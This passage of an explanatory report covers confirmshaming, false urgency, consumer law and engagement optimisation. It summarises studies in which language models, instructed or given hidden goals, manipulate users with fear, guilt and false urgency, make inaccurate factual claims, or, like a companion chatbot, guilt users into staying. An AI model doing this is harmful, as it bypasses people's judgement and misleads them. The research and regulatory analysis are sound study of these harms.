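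The first experiment had nearly 2,000 participants. About 11 per cent accepted a plain offer, 26 per cent accepted when the screens used mild dark patterns, and 42 per cent when they used aggressive ones. The mild version combined confirmshaming with other tactics, so this result can't isolate the effect of confirmshaming. The second experiment, with about 3,800 people, tested tactics separately. Confirmshaming raised acceptance from 14.8 to 19.6 per cent, while hiding information about the cost raised it to about 30 per cent.

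Built In reports that people with no more than a high-school diploma were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns, and that confirmshaming had no significant effect on participants' mood. Strahilevitz told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that such tactics seem to be "all upside for firms". That may be too strong, because participants had no reason to deal with the company again, whereas a shop that insults its regular customers every week could lose some of them. The lack of a significant effect on mood also raises doubt about whether shame influenced participants' choices. Some people may have taken the wording as a hint that declining was unwise.

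### Rules on guilt and shame

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans one kind of appeal to guilt. Item 30 of its blacklist forbids traders to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A window salesman breaks this rule if he tells a customer that he'll be out of work unless he brings back an order.

As worded, item 30 applies even when the claim is true, so the salesman breaks the rule even if his manager really has threatened to sack him. Item 12, by contrast, covers only inaccurate claims. Item 30 is also listed among the directive's "aggressive" practices, not its misleading ones. The directive therefore treats this kind of pressure as wrong in itself, separate from deception.

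One objection is that the rule also catches honest sellers. A village bookseller who tells a regular customer that the shop will close unless she buys more may be giving her information she would want, yet Item 30 appears to forbid it. The best defence is that customers can rarely check such claims, and that people should be able to turn down a product without being made to feel responsible for the seller's livelihood. The rule is also narrow. It covers only explicit statements, so the bookseller may still hint that his shop is struggling.

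Confirmshaming is not on the blacklist, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns against a similar practice in its 2023 guidelines on social media. The Board calls it "emotional steering", which means using words or images to make users feel either very good or scared, guilty or punished, so that they act against their own data protection interests. The guidelines cover choices about personal data, where EU law requires any consent to be freely given. They would apply to a health app whose button for refusing to share records read "No, I don't care about other patients", but not to D, which asks for a booking.

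In the United States, FTC staff listed confirmshaming as a dark pattern in a 2022 report. No federal rule bans it by name, so the agency has to show that a particular use is unfair or deceptive. (Political messages that shame people have much stronger protection as free speech.) In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it used confirmshaming and other tactics to enroll customers in its Prime subscription. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The case involved several tactics and ended in a settlement, so it did not establish whether confirmshaming alone is illegal.

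None of these rules clearly covers D. If the private clinic sent it, item 30 would not apply, because D doesn't mention the clinic's livelihood. The British advertising rule against causing distress without a justifiable reason fits better, since the clinic could encourage people to book without insulting them.

Item 30 doesn't cover text F either. The chatbot's "It's so lonely here when you go" asks the user to stay, not to buy anything, and it appeals to loneliness rather than a threatened livelihood. A closer case would be a chatbot telling a subscriber that the company behind it would go bankrupt if she didn't renew. But the reasoning behind item 30 applies to F fairly well. Like the salesman, the chatbot makes the customer responsible for the seller's side of the bargain, and she can't check what it tells her. If that kind of pressure is wrong even when the salesman's story is true,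 then F is objectionable whether or not the chatbot is lonely, and a regulator could act on companion chatbots' pleas to departing users without establishing whether machines have feelings.

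## Urgency and scarcity

An urgency appeal is a claim that people must act soon, such as "Sale ends tonight." A scarcity appeal is a claim that little is left, such as "Only 2 left in stock." Text E uses both, with a deadline of midnight on Friday and the phrase "lose your place," which suggests that places are few.

### True, arbitrary and false urgency

Urgency is true when something outside the sender's control sets the deadline, such as a wildfire that will reach a village by evening. Urgency is arbitrary when the deadline is real but the seller chose it, as when a gym raises its joining fee on 1 February because its marketing manager picked that date. False urgency is a claim or display that time or supply is short when it is not, such as a "one-day sale" that starts again every morning.

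Scarcity varies in the same way. A theatre may have only 40 seats left, a shoemaker may make 500 pairs when it could easily make 50,000, and a website may list a mattress as almost sold out when the warehouse is full of them.

A seller's intent can decide whether a deadline is arbitrary or false. Rijo (2026), in *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400*, reports on two Australian retailers whose sales ran past their end dates. Vuly's timer restarted twice, and James Lane had planned its extension in advance, so its customers never faced a real deadline. A shop that extends a sale only because the weekend was quiet hasn't lied about the original date, but it can't expect customers to believe its deadlines if it does this every month.

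### What time pressure does to a decision

People in a hurry look at less information. In 1988 the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which facts they looked at. With 25 seconds per choice, people mostly worked faster, but with 15 seconds they also skipped some facts and changed how they compared the options.

People with little time to decide depend more on whatever is easiest to see, which can be a sensible way to use 15 seconds. A buyer with a free evening can check what other shops charge for the same mattress, but one with ten minutes may rely on a sign the seller chose, such as "60% off", to judge whether the price is good.

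Scarcity is a cue of this kind because people often take a shortage to mean that a thing is good or that others want it. In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Worchel and colleagues offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. Students found the cookies from the emptier jar more desirable and thought they should cost more. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) says that countdown timers exploit the same bias and can create a strong fear of missing out, especially next to claims about low stock or other shoppers. The study did not test whether timers create this fear. The fear is warranted if a good offer really is about to end.

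Deadlines can also get people to do things they would otherwise put off. In an experiment published in 2010, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people vouchers for a pastry shop. Of those given three weeks to use the voucher, 31 per cent did so, compared with 6 per cent of those given two months. Steffen Altmann, Christian Traxler and Philipp Weinschenk varied the deadlines and rewards for arranging a check-up in an experiment at a dental clinic. Patients with a fairly tight deadline acted sooner than patients with none, and more of them made an appointment.

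Urgent wording alone may have much less effect. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment on dark patterns, telling people to act now did not make them more likely to accept identity-theft protection, possibly because few of them wanted it and so didn't mind missing it. People already had some reason to want the vouchers and the check-ups, and those deadlines were real.

### A real deadline that the seller invented

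Suppose a furniture shop takes £200 off a sofa until midnight on Sunday. On Monday the price goes back up and stays up. The shop has told no lies, but it chose Sunday only because it wants customers to stop thinking and buy.

That purpose is the main reason to call the deadline manipulative. Customers learn nothing about the sofa from the time limit, and it discourages them from measuring the living room or visiting the shop across the road. The economists Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou showed in 2016 that a seller often profits by making it harder for customers to come back after looking elsewhere. An offer that expires when the customer leaves discourages even a perfectly rational buyer from looking elsewhere. On Klenk's account, the shop manipulates its customers if it uses the deadline because it works, without caring whether the deadline helps them see a reason to buy.

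In the shop's defence, the customer knows the terms. The sofa will cost £200 more on Monday, which is a good reason to decide by Sunday, and she can weigh that against the risk that it won't fit through the door. There is little to object to under the hidden-influence and trickery tests. Every discount has to end at some point, and a shop can't hold a sale unless it can choose the date.

The fact that a customer knows the terms of a sale can't fully justify pressuring her with a deadline, since a robber's victim also knows the terms. But a sale differs from a robbery because a customer who misses it loses only a discount that nobody owed her.

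How much time a deadline allows matters more than who invented it. Someone buying a £1,500 sofa on the last day of a week-long sale has had a fair chance to measure the room and compare prices, but most people need more than ten minutes to choose one. If the shop chose ten minutes for that reason, it is counting on customers to decide badly, which is manipulative under both Rudinow's test and Noggle's mistake account. A real deadline therefore seems manipulative when the seller deliberately allows less time than customers reasonably need to decide.

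This test is hard to enforce because it depends on the seller's motive and on a judgement about how long people need. A regulator can much more easily check whether the price went up on Monday.

### How common the claims are

Mathur and colleagues used an automated browser to visit about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. They found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites, or about 3 per cent of sites. Low-stock messages were more common, with 632 on 581 sites. They had the browser return to the timers every four hours for five days, and counted a timer as deceptive if it reset with the same offer still running, or if it ran out but the offer remained. By this standard, 157 timers, or 40 per cent, were deceptive.

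The true figures were probably higher, because the browser examined only text on a sample of pages. It would also have missed the deception in a sale that ended on time and came back a week later. Shops could get dark patterns ready-made from 22 outside companies, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages.

More recently, consumer authorities in 25 European countries checked the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales of 314 online traders. According to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), 18 per cent used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or claims that a product was running out. More than half of those cases were misleading, or roughly one trader in ten. This doesn't show that the practice has spread since 2019, because the authorities looked at the busiest sales of the year and counted other kinds of pressure besides timers.

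### The law on false deadlines

Item 7 of the blacklist in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. The ban applies when the trader aims to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. A true deadline can deprive them of just as much time, but item 7 doesn't cover it. Item 7 also covers claims about time, not stock, so a false "Only 2 left" fits better under the directive's general ban on misleading consumers. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the directive, keep its substance and add a list of banned interface designs. The proposal is not yet law, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

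Britain has an equivalent of item 7, and its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has used consumer law against several retailers that displayed countdown timers. One was Wowcher, a discount deals website. According to RPC's *Urgently Misleading*, many of its deals stayed on sale at the same or a similar price after the timer reached zero. In July 2024, Wowcher promised to change its practices. It also gave customers more than £4 million in refunds, but these were for a paid membership it had sold through a pre-ticked box, not for the timers.

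In the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026), the mattress company Emma Sleep accepted that it had advertised "limited-time" discounts every day from December 2022 to early March 2024, and for most of 2022 before that. Whenever one offer ended, the same offer or a very similar one replaced it. One day in February 2022, its website displayed "High Demand" for a single mattress that people had viewed 6,458 times in 24 hours. Emma sold seven of them that day and had no shortage of stock. On one version of the site, two visits were enough to trigger such a message.

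The order doesn't forbid Emma to use countdown timers. Each timer must end when the offer does and state prominently what will change at that point. Emma also can't use a timer if it will run a substantially similar promotion within the next 28 days, or 21 days after a Black Friday sale. It may still choose an arbitrary deadline, but it then has to do without that offer for four weeks, which makes inventing deadlines expensive. These terms bind only Emma, but they give other retailers a good idea of what the CMA considers honest. (The CMA did less well on another part of the case. Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) reports that in July the High Court refused the order it wanted on Emma's "was/now" prices.)

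The CMA had to take Emma to court because it brought the case under its old powers. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its global turnover (CMA, 2026). According to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026), the CMA used this power on 14 October 2026 to fine Wayfair £4.8 million because products in a "24-hour flash sale" remained available at the same or a lower price afterwards. Appliances Direct had to pay £1.2 million for flash-sale banners whose discount codes kept reappearing for days.

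In the United States, the FTC has no rule on countdown timers, so here too it relies on its general power to stop deceptive practices. Under its 1964 pricing guides, sellers should not make a "limited" offer that isn't limited. The guides are not binding law, but they show how the agency interprets the statute. The 2022 FTC staff report that listed confirmshaming as a dark pattern also listed baseless countdown timers and false claims of low stock. American law therefore covers much the same practices as item 7, but the agency has to show in each case that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choice.

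### Emergency alerts

Officials who warn of a fire or flood also want people to act without thinking for long. When a warning arrives, people commonly look out of the window, ring a neighbour and search for a second source before they move. Researchers call this "milling", and the delay can be fatal.

Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed decades of research on public warnings, advise officials to be specific. A good alert states who is sending it, what the danger is, which area it threatens, what people should do and by when. For example, a sheriff might write, "Wildfire moving towards Pine Hollow. Leave by 4 p.m. on Route 9 going south. Route 12 is closed." If the message said only "Urgent! Leave now!", many residents would call someone to find out why.

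Wanting someone to decide quickly is not manipulative in itself, even if the sender hopes that nobody will stop to argue. A sheriff ordering an evacuation sets a short deadline because the fire is close. A fake countdown timer has no such reason, since the customer could think for another week and lose nothing.

False alarms can do harm even when nobody means to deceive. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

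### Text E and an honest deadline

If the private clinic charges for its test, E does almost exactly what item 7 and its British equivalent prohibit, since appointments are available all year. Item 7 is on the blacklist, so it doesn't matter that the test is good for most readers. A court might question whether several days is a "very limited time", but the general ban on misleading consumers would still apply. In the United States, the FTC could treat E as deceptive.

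It also would not help the clinic to say that an AI system wrote the message. A language model asked for "a more urgent tone" may make up a deadline. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that the same consumer rules apply to AI products as to any others. Cochrane (2026) writes for the CMA in *Direct consumer enforcement* that businesses using AI remain responsible to consumers.

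The public agency's position is less certain. Item 7, unlike item 12, doesn't mention purchasing, so it could cover a free test, but only if the agency counts as a trader. The agency has good reasons to avoid E in any case. Someone who opens the message on Saturday may conclude that she has lost her place and never book. The FTC also tells people that pressure to act immediately is a sign of a scam, so careful readers might delete E, and those who obey it get used to giving in to that pressure.

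The agency could make E true by turning away everyone who missed the Friday deadline, but that would be worse than the lie. The woman who can't leave her disabled husband alone would lose her test because she needed longer to find someone to sit with him.

A better message would use a deadline that exists for a reason: "We are holding 10.20 on Tuesday for you. If we don't hear from you by Friday, we'll offer it to someone else, and you can still book another time." This tells the reader what will change at the deadline, as the court order requires Emma's timers to do. The dental clinic evidence suggests it might also bring in more people than a reminder with no date.

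## How common emotional pressure is in AI-written messages, and whether it works

A clinic that asks a language model for a reminder might get something like text A, or something like C, D or E. How often it gets emotional pressure depends on the model's propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues. Whether those cues lead anyone to book depends on the model's efficacy, which is how far its messages change what people believe or do. A model could use manipulative cues often and still have no effect on anyone.

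In their March 2026 Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how common emotional pressure is and whether it works. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's judgement even if it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for that person. They estimated process harm by counting cues, and outcome harm by measuring whether people changed their minds or acted. The outcome estimate is crude because it also counts people who changed their minds after hearing a good argument.

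### The eight cues

The researchers looked for eight cues from a taxonomy that Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024. The examples below are invented, and imagine a chatbot that is trying to turn its user against facial recognition by the police:

- Appeal to fear, which exaggerates a danger or makes one up: "Within a year they'll log every step you take."
- Appeal to guilt: "If you do nothing, you're helping them."
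- Othering and maligning, which disparages or unfairly blames another group: "The people behind this have always despised families like yours."
- Doubt in one's environment: "You won't get the truth about this from the news."
- Doubt in one's own perception: "Are you sure that's what happened? People often misremember."
- False promise: "Sign today and they'll scrap the cameras by Monday."
- Social conformity pressure: "Everyone else on your street has objected."
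- False urgency or scarcity: "This is your last chance to object," when it isn't.

By these definitions, C contains an appeal to fear, D an appeal to guilt and E false urgency. F probably counts as an appeal to guilt, since it suggests that leaving hurts the chatbot. B contains none of the cues, because the danger it describes is real. The definition of guilt is less careful than that of fear, because it covers any attempt to make people feel they have acted badly, whether or not they have. It would include the sister who shames her brother out of driving drunk, so a count of guilt cues may include some fair reproaches.

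### How often models use them

The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning more about it. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use manipulative cues. The rest talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers didn't ask it to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone.

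The researchers counted cues only in the conversations about public policy. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one cue. When it was told only to win people over, 8.8 per cent did. Fear, guilt and maligning others were the most common cues. A sender may therefore get emotional pressure without asking for it. If cues were spread randomly, a rate of 8.8 per cent would mean that 37 per cent of five-reply conversations contained at least one, but the cues probably cluster in fewer conversations.

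The percentages are rough because an AI judge did the counting. It did well on clear cases, but on a set of borderline ones it agreed with human labellers only 57 per cent of the time. Experts agreed little with the judge on such cases, and even less with ordinary people. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is more trustworthy than either figure, since the same judge produced both.

Both figures describe models that were trying to persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations, with a second model playing the user, and found cues in 1.9 per cent of replies when the main model's task was to help the user decide. The rate in real conversations may be lower, because in the other two conditions the simulations produced far more cues than real conversations did.

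An audit of everyday conversations seems to contradict this. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 ordinary replies they examined, although nobody had told the models to persuade. The results conflict because their list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and logical argument. Logical argument appeared in 69 per cent of replies. By that standard even text A is full of persuasion, though of a rational kind.

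The researchers also applied the same list to 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common in the human comments than in the models' responses, and only people made threats. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models used even more logical argument and framing, and almost stopped inviting users to reflect. Popular comments aren't a fair sample of how people give advice, though, since strong feeling may have made them popular.

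In conversations about mental health, 53 per cent of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20 per cent overall, and appeals to positive emotion were also more common. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used positive emotion more than the other models, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. These figures don't cover companion apps, which may reply quite differently because of their design and training.

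### Whether the cues change minds

The table shows the share of people who switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, among those who started out opposed to it. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
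| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Supplements were the only topic on which telling the model to manipulate clearly changed more people's minds. On policy and investments, talking to the model moved many more people than reading the cards did, but telling it to manipulate added so little that chance could explain the difference. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in which a model given only a hidden goal steered people's decisions nearly as well as one given explicit psychological tactics.

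Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were associated with changes of mind in the policy conversations. They later corrected this analysis after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. People were less likely to adopt the model's position, or to act on it, if the model had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their belief if it had maligned others or cast doubt on sources such as the news. Maligning a group also plays on people's feelings, usually anger or contempt, so the result doesn't show that emotional appeals fail in general.

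These correlations don't show that fear puts people off, because a model may start using fear when a reader resists. Suppose a model always opens with facts, and half of its conversations end in agreement by the second message. The other readers keep objecting, so it warns them of disaster, and most of them still disagree at the end. Fear would then be correlated with failure even if it had won over a few people whom nothing else would have persuaded. Similarly, patients on the strongest drugs often die sooner because doctors give those drugs to the sickest.

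Maligning others could look effective because the model does it with users who were already inclined to agree. A user who complains about politicians, for example, invites the model to join in. The researchers also ran many such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some of the links may be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that models don't change tactics much when people resist. Poungpeth and colleagues had simulated users reply in 15 styles, including an argumentative one, and the models' mix of techniques stayed largely the same. But those models had no goal that an objection could block. In a better test, researchers would randomly choose, before each conversation, the single cue the model must use.

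Shen and colleagues tested whether software that detects manipulation can predict how much people's beliefs will change. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to depend on it or spend money. The researchers then applied four published methods for judging manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores were not significantly related to how much beliefs had changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, was weakly related.

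Cue detectors used as a safeguard therefore can't be relied on to predict a text's effect. They may still be good at finding manipulation, which can harm people through the process itself even if it fails to persuade them. Shen and colleagues also measured only the size of the change in users' views, not its direction, so a user who moved away from the model's view counted the same as one who moved toward it.

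### Facts, true and false

AI systems can out-persuade even experts in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The larger trials of AI persuasion mostly concern politics, and in them facts account for most of the persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions. When told only to be as persuasive as it could, the model moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. When told to supply facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points. Two methods that take a more personal approach did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the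 listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached a similar conclusion from election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, using facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion out of 27 strategies, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. This correlation has the same weakness as the one for fear. But Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that the models lost more than half of their persuasive effect when they could not use facts. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them especially wary of emotional appeals.

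*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on what facts contribute to AI persuasion. They involved 2,193 Americans, most of whom talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The system still weakened people's belief about as well when they knew it would try to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the system to persuade without evidence or argument, which left it with little besides rapport, stories and feeling. However, a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence may matter less to someone who is deciding whether to give money or book a test.

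"Facts" in these studies means claims that someone could check, and many of them were false. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims rated as accurate. But for the version of GPT-4o released in March 2025, the share was 62 per cent when the model had instructions to use facts, and 78 per cent when it had other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left in all three countries. (The newest models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025, and today's may make fewer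 mistakes.)

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of good facts. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

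Making a large number of claims is a problem for rational persuasion even if every claim is true. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and nobody can check 25 claims in that time. Persuasion ranges from using evidence that people could examine to using evidence that they have to take on trust, and C is at the bad end of this range. "You have a one in five chance of dying of this cancer" contains no emotional language beyond the fact it claims to report, and neither a reader nor an AI judge can tell it from a fair warning without knowing the true figure.

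### Getting people to act

Results differ when researchers measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion with information more directly than the earlier trials had. In March 2026, 9,950 British adults talked with one of four AI models and then had the chance to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. A control group talked with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling.

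The researchers assigned the persuading models one of eight strategies. One used vivid images and stories of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. Another led people to imagine how they would feel later if they failed to act. A third gave facts and expert findings.

Facts were among the best strategies for changing what people thought of the petition, but the worst for getting them to sign it. They raised signing by 16.2 percentage points over the control group, while the other strategies averaged about 20. Neither of the two emotional strategies raised it by more than 20.6 points, which was no better than some drier methods. Helping people plan when and how they would sign, for example, raised it by 21.2 points. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, raising it by 23.7 points.

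This result fits the earlier ones better than it seems to. In the petition experiments, changes of opinion came mostly from people who hadn't already supported the cause, and extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already thinks farmers treat pigs badly doesn't need more facts about pigs, but she may need a push to sign. A strategy's effect on opinions didn't predict its effect on signing. A health service therefore can't use the political trials that measured only opinions, or studies of fear appeals that measured only intentions, to determine whether B would fill more appointments than A.

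In another trial, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters about climate change that an AI system had written as if from the future. The letters stirred the parents' feelings, but there was no consistent evidence that they led parents to do more about the climate.

Several differences could explain why the petition experiments went better. Readers can't get replies to their doubts from a letter, and in their 2025 trials Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Signing a petition takes a minute, while acting on climate change may take much longer. Some parents may also have found a letter from the future contrived. The emotional strategy in the petition experiments came with a specific request, which also seems to make fear appeals more effective.

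### Health messages

Few trials seem to compare emotional with factual AI-written health messages. The nearest evidence is the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which participants chose between two invented products for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other with less risk of side effects. As the table shows, 55 per cent of those who initially preferred the product the model was not promoting switched when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent when it was given only a goal. Manipulation may therefore work better on health choices than on political opinions.

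It is unclear whether emotional pressure caused the difference, because the researchers didn't count cues in these conversations. The model may have frightened people, or it may have made false claims, which the other version had instructions to avoid. The version with only a goal was also a weak comparison. It did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its script on health.

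The change in preference didn't change participants' behaviour either. When the researchers offered them a trial of the supplement in exchange for part of their bonus, about 11 per cent accepted after talking with the manipulative model, compared with about 10 per cent in each of the other groups. On this evidence, a private clinic that told a model to manipulate its patients might get more of them to say they wanted the test without getting more to pay for it. But giving up part of a bonus for an unknown supplement is very different from booking a cancer test that a doctor recommends.

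Emotional wording may also do harm without changing opinions. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models added emotion to fallacious arguments such as "Sometimes flu vaccines don't work; therefore vaccines are useless". They added a sentence of story or imagery, or used more loaded or vivid words, but kept the faulty logic. The emotional framing made people worse at spotting the fallacies. Someone who misses a fallacy may still reject the argument's conclusion, so a trial that measures only opinions can miss this harm.

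Like A, B leaves out false alarms and needless operations, though its argument isn't a fallacy. If vivid writing makes people less critical in general, a reader picturing hospital beds and morphine may be less likely to notice what is missing than one who sees only the figures. A health service comparing the two texts could also ask readers afterwards what else they would want to know.

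## How optimising for engagement favours emotional appeals

A health service that sends one text to some patients and a different text to others will probably keep whichever fills more appointments. An AI system can compare thousands of texts this way every day without anyone needing to read them. This is called engagement optimisation when success is measured by how much people use a product, such as through clicks, replies, session length and return visits. It can fill a product with emotional pressure that nobody asked for.

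### Generate, measure, keep, repeat

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate many variants of a message.
2. Show each variant to some users and measure how they respond.
3. Keep the variants that get the most response, or show them more often.
4. Write new variants that resemble the winners, and start again.

Suppose a health app has a language model write 100 notifications about cancer screening, of which 90 are plain and ten happen to be frightening. Users open 5 per cent of the plain ones and 6 per cent of the frightening ones. Each day the app divides its notifications between the two kinds in proportion to how many of each users opened the day before. The ratio of frightening to plain notifications therefore grows by a fifth every day.

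| Days of selection | Share of notifications that are frightening | Share of all notifications that users open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 81% | 5.8% |
| 30 | 96% | 6.0% |

After a month, almost every notification is frightening. A manager who looks only at how many are opened sees steady improvement. The change resulted from someone's decision to count openings, even though nobody at the company set out to frighten users.

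Chance slows this process less than one might expect. Even if the app shows each variant to only 1,000 people, a frightening variant will beat a plain one about five times in six.

The example leaves out the fourth step, which can make things worse. Once nearly all the notifications are frightening, they compete with each other, and some of the new ones will be more frightening than the old ones. A model that keeps writing variations on B may eventually write something like C, with its false one-in-five risk. If more people open C, the app will send more of it, because a count of openings doesn't measure whether the figure is true.

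Optimising for engagement doesn't always favour fear. If users opened reassuring notifications more often, the app would end up sending those. If it counted tests taken instead of notifications opened, B might lose its advantage, because there is much less evidence that frightening messages change behaviour than that they change intentions. Whether real products drift towards emotional pressure depends on what people respond to and what companies measure.

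### Social media feeds

Social media companies have optimised for engagement longer than most companies. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that they earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they need people to stay and see the ads. Their ranking algorithms choose among posts other people have written.

In 2017, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues studied Twitter debates on contentious subjects and found an early sign that emotion helps posts spread. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports their finding that each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20 per cent, so four such words would roughly double it. But later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results, and the correlation doesn't show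 what the algorithm contributed, since people who like angry tweets may simply follow angry accounts.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated the algorithm's choices from those of users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. At about that time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

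The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more sadness and anxiety, and more hostility to the other political side, and they left readers feeling angrier. They made readers slightly happier too, so the algorithm seems to have favoured strong feeling in general, especially anger.

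Participants wanted the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them less than those from the chronological set, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so for politics, at least, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

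The study covers one platform over a few weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and their choices more extreme.

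Replies may explain some of the anger. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. People mostly followed accounts whose posts expressed their own values, but the posts that X promoted tended slightly to oppose them. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, while their replies matched them much less. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post to call it disgusting may therefore be shown more posts that they find disgusting.

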